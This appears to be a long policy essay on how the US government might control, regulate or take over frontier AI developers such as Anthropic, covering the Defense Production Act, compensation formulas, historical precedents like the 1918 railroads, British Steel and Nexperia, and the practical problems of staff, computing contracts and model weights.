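Title I also lets the President make a company accept a contract it is able to perform. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. If an AI developer had 100,000 specialised chips, an allocation order might reserve 30,000 for defence work while the company kept running all 100,000. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government has hardly used the allocation power since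 Korea.

Title III lets the government finance new capacity through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. The government could use it to help pay for a data centre, but only if a company wanted the money. Title VII lets the government demand information, a power President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests.

None of these powers would put officials in charge of a company. The old requisition power might have come closer, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Most of the Act's remaining provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a President who wanted to repeat the February threat after that date would need Congress to extend them again.

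The Pentagon could have made two demands under Title I. The more modest one was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, covered by the power to allocate services on any necessary conditions. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. The Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

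A demand to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend. Some federal agencies believe the Act can make companies supply products they don't normally make. Baker disagrees, because Congress never clearly granted that power. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim broad economic powers under ambiguous laws, and it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

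Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI had relied on an old law that only fills gaps in the courts' powers, so the Pentagon would have a better statute to rely on. Anthropic might also claim that training decisions are speech protected by the First Amendment. No court has settled that question for AI models.

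An order to hand over the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, would fall somewhere between these demands. The weights already exist, but developers such as Anthropic normally sell access to a model and keep the weights secret. The order might also be a taking, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But the developer would keep its own copy, so the developer and the government could disagree about how much it had lost.

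A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime, but the government does not gain control of its plant. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go to court within days. He also thought the Pentagon might get what it wanted without issuing an order if the company found the threat credible enough.

### Other laws the President might use

Four other laws are plausible candidates. Two of them descend from the powers that presidents used in the two World Wars.

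| Law | When the President can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 | When a company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order | The company's plant or other facility |
| Wartime transport clause | In time of war | Any transport system |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 | After he proclaims a war or threat of war; for radio, other emergencies too | Communications networks and stations |
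| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | After he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | Transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest |

Section 18, now section 3816 of title 50 of the US Code, is the only one that clearly lets the President operate a factory. Suppose the Army uses it to order a copy of an AI model without usage restrictions, for delivery in ten days. If the developer refuses, the President can, even in peacetime, take immediate possession of its facilities and run them to produce what the Army ordered.

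The wording of section 18 suits tanks better than software. It covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services. Model weights on a disk might count as an article, but access to a model over the internet probably would not. Congress must also have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A special military version of a model might meet this condition, but it is doubtful that a general-purpose model used by millions of civilians would.

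Seizing the developer's offices might also not give the President control of most of the computers it uses, because they could belong to other companies. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Section 18 lets the President seize only the facilities of the company that failed to fill the order. He would have to place separate orders with the data centres' owners, who would probably comply, and he would then have no reason to seize their facilities.

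The transport clause is the modern version of the 1916 law used to take over the railroads. It still lets the President use a transport system for purposes connected with the emergency, but an AI developer is not a transport system, however broadly he defines the emergency. The clause also requires a state of war. Truman relied on the 1916 law in 1948, when the Second World War had not yet formally ended.

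Under the Communications Act, the President could close communications facilities or put a government department in control of them. This might cut off access to a model or give the military control of the networks that carry it. The government would have a weak argument that a data centre answering users over the internet is itself a communications facility, because most of the centre's work is computing and the network only delivers the results. An owner who rejects the President's offer of compensation gets 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. For the railroads in 1918, the figure was up to 90 per cent.

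The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to blocking transactions than to running a company. The President could freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI developer or stop the company from dealing with certain foreign customers. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that took part. Some foreign ownership would hardly justify taking over an American company's management.

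### A takeover with and without Congress

If Congress passed an Act authorising the takeover of AI developers, the President would be in the first of the three categories that Justice Jackson described in the steel case, where presidential power is strongest. Wilson was in that position when he took over the railroads. The owners could still sue over compensation. They could also object on free speech grounds, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the President.

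Without a new Act, the result would depend partly on the purpose of the takeover. If the President seized a developer to obtain a military model but ignored the procedure in section 18, a court could place the seizure in Jackson's weakest category, because Congress had provided a lawful route and the President had not used it. Justice Clark objected to Truman's seizure for the same reason.

A seizure to stop the release of a dangerous model would be a closer case, since section 18 does not deal with releases. Truman lost in 1952 partly because Congress had refused in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to end strikes. Congress has held no comparable vote on AI developers, and the lapse of the requisition power after the Korean War is weaker evidence of what Congress wants. The President could therefore claim that Congress had left the question open, which would put the seizure in Jackson's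 middle category. Judges would probably be more sympathetic if a model were already disrupting hospitals than if officials only feared what it might do.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. If Congress debated a power to take over AI developers and voted it down, the owners would have the same kind of evidence against a takeover that the steel companies used.

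### Control over releases and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government controlled the release of two AI models without operating the company that made them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, telling Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, as *Sovereign by necessity* explains. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access.

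The reason for the order is still disputed. Anthropic said officials believed they knew of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Fable 5, but had given the company no specifics. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted the government to the problem. Anthropic argued that the issue was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. Some analysts thought the aim was to keep Mythos from the Chinese government, but The Cairo Review doubts that this was the main reason. Many of the details remain classified.

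On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day review, hours before he was due to sign it, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model already on sale.

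For 18 days, the government took away Anthropic's choice about whether to sell its newest product, but the company's managers kept their jobs and their authority over everything else, so this was regulation rather than operational control. The owners bore the cost and would have had difficulty claiming compensation, because the government had not occupied anything and the company itself had chosen to withdraw the models from Americans. The owners of the gold mines that the government closed in 1942 received no compensation, although they had lost their whole business.

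This difference in cost gives the government a reason to prefer restrictions to a takeover. The Cairo Review predicts that AI developers will stay privately owned while officials gain more say over testing, access and release, partly because a direct takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution.

### The proposals for public shareholdings

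Two proposals in June 2026 would have given the public part of the AI companies' profits. On 5 June, Trump said his team would "look into" having the companies give Americans an ownership stake. Officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest developers, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would pay the tax in shares to a public fund.

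The two proposals would treat existing owners differently. Suppose a developer is worth $900 billion. If the government bought a tenth of it at the market price, it would pay $90 billion and the sellers would lose nothing. If Sanders's tax took half, the owners would lose shares worth $450 billion without payment. They would probably argue that a tax of that size on three named companies was really a taking that required just compensation.

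Neither stake would necessarily change who managed the company. A tenth of the shares would rarely be enough to choose its directors, but half might be if the public fund had full voting rights and used them. Sanders's plan could therefore amount to nationalisation of control as well as ownership.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objected that foreign customers would not trust an AI company partly owned by the US government. If he is right, the purchase would reduce the value of the government's shares. The suspension of Fable 5 gives his argument some support. Although the government owned no part of Anthropic, the suspension reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology.

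### Applying the 1918 formula to a company that loses money

If Congress did authorise operational control of an AI developer, it might copy the railroad formula of 1918, which paid owners their average annual operating income over the previous three years. For a developer that lost $2 billion in the first year and $5 billion in the second, then earned $1 billion in the third, that average would be a loss of $2 billion a year.

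Under a literal reading of the formula, the owners would pay the government to take their company. A court would be very unlikely to allow that, so the guarantee would presumably be zero. But if investors valued the same company at $900 billion, a 5 per cent return on that value would be $45 billion a year.

| Basis for the annual payment | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year average, as in 1918 | (–$2 billion – $5 billion + $1 billion) ÷ 3 | Nothing |
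| Latest year's income | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 per cent on $40 billion that investors have put in | 0.05 × $40 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 per cent on a market value of $900 billion | 0.05 × $900 billion | $45 billion |

The gap is so large because past earnings are a reasonable guide to the value of a mature railroad, but not to the value of a company that investors expect to grow quickly. Accounting widens the gap, because an AI developer usually deducts the cost of training a model in the year it spends the money, even if the model brings in revenue for several years. A railroad that built a freight yard did not deduct the whole cost from that year's operating income.

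More generous accounting would not fix the formula. Suppose $6 billion of the second year's costs went on training a model with a useful life of three years. Spreading that cost evenly over the three years would cut the second year's loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, but it would also turn the third year's $1 billion profit into a loss of the same size. The three-year average would still be a loss of about $1.3 billion.

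The owners would therefore invoke the 1918 Act's exception for averages that were "plainly inequitable". Its grounds included recent spending and undeveloped or abnormal conditions, all of which would apply to a fast-growing AI developer. But Congress provided no other formula for such cases. An AI developer's entire payment would depend on an exception that was only a fallback for most railroads.

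The government would have a good argument against paying $45 billion. A company that earns $1 billion a year is worth $900 billion only because investors expect much larger profits later. If the government runs it for two years and returns it in the position it would have reached anyway, the owners lose only two years of modest profits and keep the later profits that made the company valuable.

If the takeover instead delays every future profit by two years, the loss is much larger. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $900 billion in two years is worth about $816 billion today. The owners lose $84 billion, or roughly the $45 billion a year in the table. If a competitor overtakes the company in the meantime, they could lose far more. The right payment therefore depends on how far the takeover sets the company back, which nobody can know when control begins.

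The Supreme Court bases compensation for temporary takings on the rent the property would fetch, but this doesn't remove the problem. A tenant who could keep only two years of profits would not normally pay $45 billion a year for a company that earns $1 billion. The military might value the model enough to pay that, but courts generally award the market value of property, not its special value to the government.

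Interim payments would matter even more than in 1918. Suppose the President estimated the compensation at $2 billion a year and paid 90 per cent of it ($1.8 billion) while the case was in court. If the judges later decided on $45 billion a year, the government would owe another $43.2 billion for each year of control. At the 6 per cent interest that Congress set in 1918, each year of delay in paying that sum would add about $2.6 billion. If the President had estimated zero, the owners would have had no income from the company until the ruling.

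Besides paying the owners, the government would probably have to cover the developer's operating losses if its own decisions caused them. Suppose the developer takes in $61 billion a year and spends $60 billion, mostly on computers rented under long contracts. If the government moves half of the computers to defence work and the company loses half of its revenue, it will take in $30.5 billion but still owe $60 billion, a loss of $29.5 billion a year. Railroads also had large fixed costs, but in wartime they were carrying more paying traffic than ever.

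### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

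Since the listing, a court can look up Anthropic's share price for any trading day instead of estimating the company's value from occasional private deals. Published accounts will also give both sides better evidence about earnings. But a market price settles the dispute over value only if the law specifies which day's price to use, and Anthropic's value has changed quickly. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put it at $380 billion in February. At the offer price in November, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. A 5 per cent annual return would have been $19 billion on the February value and $75 billion on the November value.

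Even the company's value on a given day can be uncertain. Adevărul reports that the shares closed on the first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price of $83, and that the company was then worth about $1.27 trillion. If it was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, it should have been worth about $1.76 trillion at the close. The lower figure may leave out shares that employees and investors are entitled to but don't yet hold. At 5 per cent a year, the difference between the two valuations comes to about $24 billion annually.

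If the company is publicly traded, the threat of a takeover can also change the compensation. Suppose the hypothetical company's value falls from $900 billion to $600 billion when officials first discuss control. A return based on the new price would be $30 billion a year instead of $45 billion. The owners would ask for compensation based on the earlier price, and the government might answer that the price had already been falling for other reasons.

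A listed company also has many more owners. Amodei and his six co-founders together hold only about 10 per cent of Anthropic, so a private understanding with them would not bind most of the shareholders. If the directors of a listed company accepted a low rent, a shareholder would probably sue them. When Burleson took over the telephones in 1918, AT&T's president told him to set the payment himself, and its shareholders kept their $8 dividend. An AI developer that pays no dividend would lack such an obvious starting point for setting the payment.

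The listing does make it easier for the government to buy shares. At the market value of $900 billion, a tenth of the company would cost $90 billion, the same as two years of payments under operational control at $45 billion a year. The government would keep the shares after the emergency, whereas under operational control it would have to return the whole company.

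## Management, investment and duration in a takeover of an AI developer

Even if Congress settled the legal authority for a takeover and the payment to the owners, the government would still have to run the company. Writers on the subject disagree about whether officials could do it, and some think they shouldn't try.

### Who should run the developers

The Cairo Review's prediction that developers will stay private while officials gain more say over them rests on a wider argument for gradual control. A government can meet many of its security aims with smaller measures, such as placing inspectors inside a company, setting security rules for staff, limiting releases or buying shares. Each costs less than a takeover, and officials can add another whenever they become more worried. Events in 2026 mostly fit this view. In June, for example, there was a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to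 a "Public Wealth Fund", which Anthropic stayed out of, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). But the argument holds only if officials remain no more than moderately worried. If they came to believe that the next model could endanger the country, the cost and legal difficulty of a takeover might no longer deter them.

jhallard, who has a few years of technical experience at a frontier AI developer, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials could take control of such a company but would probably ruin it. AI developers need land, electricity and machinery, as heavy industry does, but nobody has a reliable recipe for a better AI model, whereas a steel mill repeats a known process. A good model also helps its developer build the next one, because it attracts users, whose activity provides income and training data,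 and helps the staff write software. In jhallard's imagined scenario, government pressure reverses this cycle, and officials end up in charge of a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if they failed as businesses. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes splitting each company in two. A public research body, similar to the national laboratories, would develop the models under the oversight of Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the computers and charge for their use. Anthropic has not failed so far, and investors paid a record sum for its shares in November.

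Spencer Ackerman wants nationalisation regardless of how the companies perform. After some readers took his October column for a bailout plan, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees nationalisation as a question of sovereignty and calls the Defense Production Act a possible "lever of victory". The Act does not transfer ownership of a company, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so Ackerman's plan would need much more than a President's support.

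Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both full nationalisation and partial government shareholdings. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas and customers decide which work. Under government ownership, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with the risks through general regulations and broad-based taxes.

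During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work), Futurism reported. But he added that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". A journalist quoted in the same article thought Altman did not want the government to nationalise AI companies, at least for now.

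### Staff who can leave

Railroad workers had little reason to resign in 1918. Their wages were rising, and a driver who left one line for another would probably still have worked for the government. The government's power over workers was limited even in the Second World War. The War Labor Disputes Act made strikes at seized plants illegal but still allowed each worker to resign.

AI researchers have better alternatives. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard writes that many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to care more about their work than about another million dollars. At first, people would stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork, so a job would take twice as long. Officials would find these early signs of trouble hard to see. Then three or four senior people might leave within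 a month, and their teams would have to reorganise around systems that only those people had fully understood.

No government has taken over a frontier AI developer, so there are no figures for how many employees would resign. Indirect evidence suggests that some would. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety, and in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That warning is weak evidence, because companies routinely include it when they sell shares.

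Recruiting the researchers who leave may not help a competitor much either. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but had not caught up with the leading developers when jhallard was writing. If a developer's value lies in how well its team works together, a takeover could destroy that value without any rival gaining it.

The reason for the takeover would probably affect who left. In early December 2026, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. These employees might stay if the government slowed the work down and resign if it ordered them to remove a model's safeguards. Colleagues who had joined to build the best models might do the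 opposite.

Pay is the easiest part of the problem to solve. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil-service salaries and let anyone dissatisfied leave. That might work after a crash in the AI industry, when other employers were cutting pay too, but it would be risky at a thriving company. It would also save relatively little. Suppose 200 key researchers earn $5 million a year each, or $1 billion in total. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the researchers' pay would equal about 6 per cent of a year's computing bill. When McAdoo ran the railroads, he paid his regional directors well below the highest private salaries but enough to keep experienced people.

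Automating research may weaken the staff's position. In jhallard's example, a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers fails under pressure, while one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research resembles an ordinary defence contractor. Officials know how to deal with executives, whom they can replace or threaten with legal action. A takeover might therefore be much easier for a government that waits a few years. But nobody knows how much research will be automated, and the last few researchers might become more valuable as the others leave.

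### Paying for chips that age quickly

Railroad track wears out slowly, so most of a line would still have carried trains after two years without improvements. An AI model can lose much of its commercial value within months, when a competitor releases a better one, and the chips that run it also age faster than rails.

Much of Anthropic's spending on computing goes on future models. According to the prospectus it filed in October 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.4 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion, more than a third of revenue. Capital spending on the US railroads in 1919 was about 11 per cent of their revenue, though the comparison is inexact because Anthropic's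 figure includes the running costs of research as well as lasting improvements.

A temporary operator could exploit this. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Without the $5.9 billion, it would have reported a profit of about $5.2 billion. Officials could stop most training, announce that they had made the company profitable, and return it to its owners with nothing new to sell. This would be like deferring maintenance on a railroad, but the damage would appear much sooner.

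Short-lived equipment suits a temporary operator better than railroad track in one respect, because the operator can use up a larger share of its value before leaving. Suppose the government orders new track and new computing capacity on the day it takes control. The track takes six months to lay and lasts 30 years, while the computing capacity takes 15 months to arrive and lasts five years.

| Length of control | Share of the track's life that falls under control | Share of the computers' life that falls under control |
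|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 per cent | None |
| Two years | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Four years | 12 per cent | 55 per cent |

The 15-month figure comes from Anthropic's statement that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. For the first year or so, a government operator would therefore be using computers that the owners had ordered. Good results in that period would be little evidence of the quality of the government's investment decisions. If it ordered too little, the company would suffer only later, perhaps after decontrol.

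The company's existing computing orders would be an immediate burden. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. One of them, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year.

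As a private company, Anthropic can cover the gap for some time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed. Together, these sums would pay for about two years of the five contracts even if the company earned nothing. After that it would need higher revenue or new investors, and investors would be unlikely to buy more shares in a company whose profits went to the government.

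Customers might not fill the gap either. The main concern in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) is that the company's costs are fixed while its customers are free to leave. McAdoo could raise freight rates by 25 per cent because most shippers had no other railroad to use. A government that raised the price of Claude would send customers to OpenAI or to a free model. Schneier and Sanders's plan has the same weakness. An electricity utility can recover its costs because its customers can't easily switch, but Schneier and Sanders themselves say that free models undercut the leading AI companies.

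Taxpayers would then have to pay. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Congress manages about $200 billion a year in research and development, so the five contracts alone would take about half of it. The government could cancel some of them, but it would have to compensate the suppliers and would have less capacity for new models. In jhallard's scenario, the threat of a takeover helps cause the company's crisis by frightening away investors, and the government ends up rescuing the company by guaranteeing the contracts in exchange for seats on the board.

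### Model weights and other companies' computers

The most valuable thing officials could seize is the model's weights, which are a set of numbers. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model.

The government could copy a model's weights and leave the company running its own copy, whereas a locomotive can pull only one train at a time. If officials wanted only the current model, they would therefore have little need to manage the developer. But decontrol would be harder to complete than it was for the railroads. A railroad owner could inspect the returned locomotives, while an AI developer could not easily check that the government had deleted every copy of its weights. If one copy leaked, the company could not make the weights secret again.

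A copy of the weights would also be of limited use for building the next model, which takes training data, software and people who know which experiments failed. jhallard expects a model obtained by compulsion to fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. The lag may matter little for routine military work, where reliability is often more important, but it would matter in cyberwarfare, where a small advantage can be decisive.

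Most of the computers Anthropic uses belong to other companies. They run on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so officials could not simply move all its work to whichever data centre they controlled. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. The Railroad Administration controlled nearly every line and terminal a train might need, whereas officials running a single AI developer would have to negotiate with its rivals for computing power or issue separate orders to them.

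Part of the supply chain lies outside American jurisdiction. Anthropic told investors that it depended on advanced chips from Taiwan, particularly those made by TSMC, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A President could give defence orders priority at an American data centre but could not seize a factory in Taiwan.

Buying shares might not give the government control over the company's managers either. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. If so, the government could own a large part of the company and still have to persuade the founders to do what it wants.

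### British Steel, from control to ownership

Two peacetime takeovers of 2025 show how some of these problems develop. The first began in April, when the British Parliament gave ministers the power to direct British Steel's operations. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, had been preparing to close its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which it said were losing £700,000 a day. Jingye kept legal title while the government controlled operations, as with the railways in 1939.

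The government kept the furnaces running at a high cost. It had provided £484 million in working capital by May 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* reported that the National Audit Office put the cost at about £1.3 million a day. This does not prove that officials ran the plant worse than Jingye had, because Jingye's £700,000 was its own estimate of its losses, while working capital also pays for raw materials that the company will later turn into steel and sell.

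Ministers failed to find private investors or agree a rescue plan with Jingye. Parliament then passed a nationalisation Act, and the state became the owner on 16 July 2026, about 15 months after taking control. The government appointed new leaders to stabilise the company and plan a change to lower-carbon steelmaking. When Jingye bought the company in 2020, it promised to invest £1.2 billion over ten years, including in electric furnaces that it never built. A temporary operator had little reason to build the furnaces, so they now depend on the permanent operator.

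The payment remains in dispute. The business minister, Peter Kyle, said that an independent assessor would decide what the government owed, possibly nothing, according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*. Jingye had paid £70 million for British Steel, and the company's losses of £700,000 a day would have equalled that in 100 days. But Jingye also wants payment for its later investment. Legit.ng's *British Steel Nationalisation Sparks Compensation Battle with Chinese Firm* reported that the government would publish draft compensation rules in the autumn. In late August, Jingye complained that it had still received no substantive reply to its claim, according to SteelOrbis' *Jingye renews compensation demand following UK nationalization of British Steel*.

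British Steel is the best precedent for the kind of AI takeover Schneier and Sanders have in mind, because its owner wanted to close the business, but it is a poor guide to the seizure of a successful company. Blast furnaces need constant care, but a steelworks doesn't have to invent something new every few months as an AI developer does. Steelworkers in Scunthorpe also have fewer rival employers to move to than an AI developer's staff do.

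### Nexperia and the limits of a national order

In September 2025, the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars and electronics. It said it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. A Dutch court also took control of the company away from its Chinese owner, Wingtech, though Wingtech kept its shares.

The Chinese parts of the business did not follow. Nexperia packaged many of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China, and the Chinese government temporarily banned their export, which left carmakers short of parts. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the shortage eased after both governments reversed their measures, but that the company is still split between its Dutch and Chinese sides. The Dutch side accuses the defendants of building a separate, competing supply chain in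 China.

Both sides then went to court in their own countries. In September 2026, a court in Dongguan froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets in China, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*. In November, a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech and its founder for about $2 billion.

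The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed doing so, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). In Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, Wingtech says the proposal would leave it with the Chinese operations and only a minority share of the rest. Wingtech's account is one-sided. The Dongguan court has also barred transfers of some shares and patents, which would make any sale harder.

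An American takeover of an AI developer could meet similar resistance if the company had offices or data centres abroad. A foreign court might forbid local staff to obey the new managers, or a foreign government might seize the local computers in retaliation. The danger would be greater if those computers held a copy of the model's weights, because the foreign operation could then keep offering the current model without the American one, though it would have much more difficulty training a successor. A developer whose foreign offices only handled sales would have less to lose than Nexperia did.

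### A single national project

Some supporters of public control would combine the leading developers rather than take over only one, mainly for safety. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joins in. A single American project could stop for three months to test a model without falling behind a domestic rival.

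A national project that came with a ban on private competitors would still have foreign rivals. A law could also stop the domestic race without a takeover. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested rules on 30 November 2026 that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, objected that only large companies could afford to comply. His objection would apply even more strongly to a national project with such a ban.

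Officials might also be less cautious than the companies. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic because it wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. If one project did all the testing, no competitor's researchers would notice what it had missed.

The second argument is that competing developers waste money by doing the same work. Schneier and Sanders think cooperation could reduce the number of large training runs, along with their cost and environmental damage. If three developers each spend $12 billion a year on similar models, a combined project might save up to $24 billion. But if the three are trying different approaches and only one will work, a combined project that funds all three saves nothing, and one that funds a single approach has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly.

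How much this matters depends on how different the developers are. Schneier and Sanders consider the best models largely interchangeable, which makes the developers' duplicated work look wasteful. jhallard points out that OpenAI's early bet on models that reason step by step gave it a lasting lead in mathematics and science. The railroads gained from unified operation in 1918 because everyone knew the system had to move more freight. Janson and Yoo's warning about public ownership of changing technologies applies better to AI than it did to the telephones. The advantage of competition may be temporary, though, since other developers can copy an approach once it has been shown to work.

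The third issue is who would hold the power. Ackerman, like Schneier and Sanders, objects to leaving it with a few private owners, and public ownership would at least give voters some influence. Thierer answers that government control of communication technologies has threatened speech and freedom in the past. A President who controlled the only frontier developer could use its models against opponents, and there would be no competing company to refuse him. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent this, but Congress supervises secret military programmes less openly than civilian research.

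Employees are another check, because they can refuse to take part. If jhallard is right about automation, that check will weaken as the models become more powerful. A takeover would then be easier to carry out, and mishandling it would be more dangerous.

### What would end control

Most wartime controls were tied to some event that would end them, even if the event was a poor choice. The time limit on federal control of the railroads depended on a peace treaty, the duration of Ukraine's takeovers depends on martial law, and the 1943 Act required the government to return a plant within 60 days after production recovered. A takeover to contain a dangerous technology has no comparable event, because the technology does not go away.

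Congress could set a date on which government control would end unless both houses renewed it. Owners and lenders could then plan, and officials would have to justify an extension. But the date would not depend on whether the danger had passed, and staff who expected the old managers back in a year might wait for them.

Congress could instead make the end of government control depend on safety. In a memo published the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. The government might return a company to its owners once it had passed such a test. But if certifying a model took nine months and a new one was ready every six, some model would always be uncertified and control would never end. Testing the company's procedures instead of each model would avoid this, though a company could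 more easily comply with procedures only on paper.

A permanent regulator could also replace the emergency operator, much as the ICC took over from the Railroad Administration in 1920. Amodei's proposals would give the government most of the powers it would need for this. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them, so a government that took over a developer now would have no such regulator to hand it to.

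The longer government control lasted, the less of their lead the American developers might have when they were returned to their owners. In early 2026, jhallard put that lead over Chinese developers at about seven months. If control slowed all the American developers by a third while the Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink by four months a year and disappear in 21 months. The Chinese developers might slow down too, if part of their progress comes from copying American models. But if the American government saw the lead shrinking, it would have a new reason to keep control, even if control was causing the lead to shrink.

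Ending the original order may not be enough to return control of a company to its owner. The Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia in November 2025, about two months after issuing it. A year later Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, had still not regained control, because the court's separate decision remained in force and the two halves of the company had become competitors.
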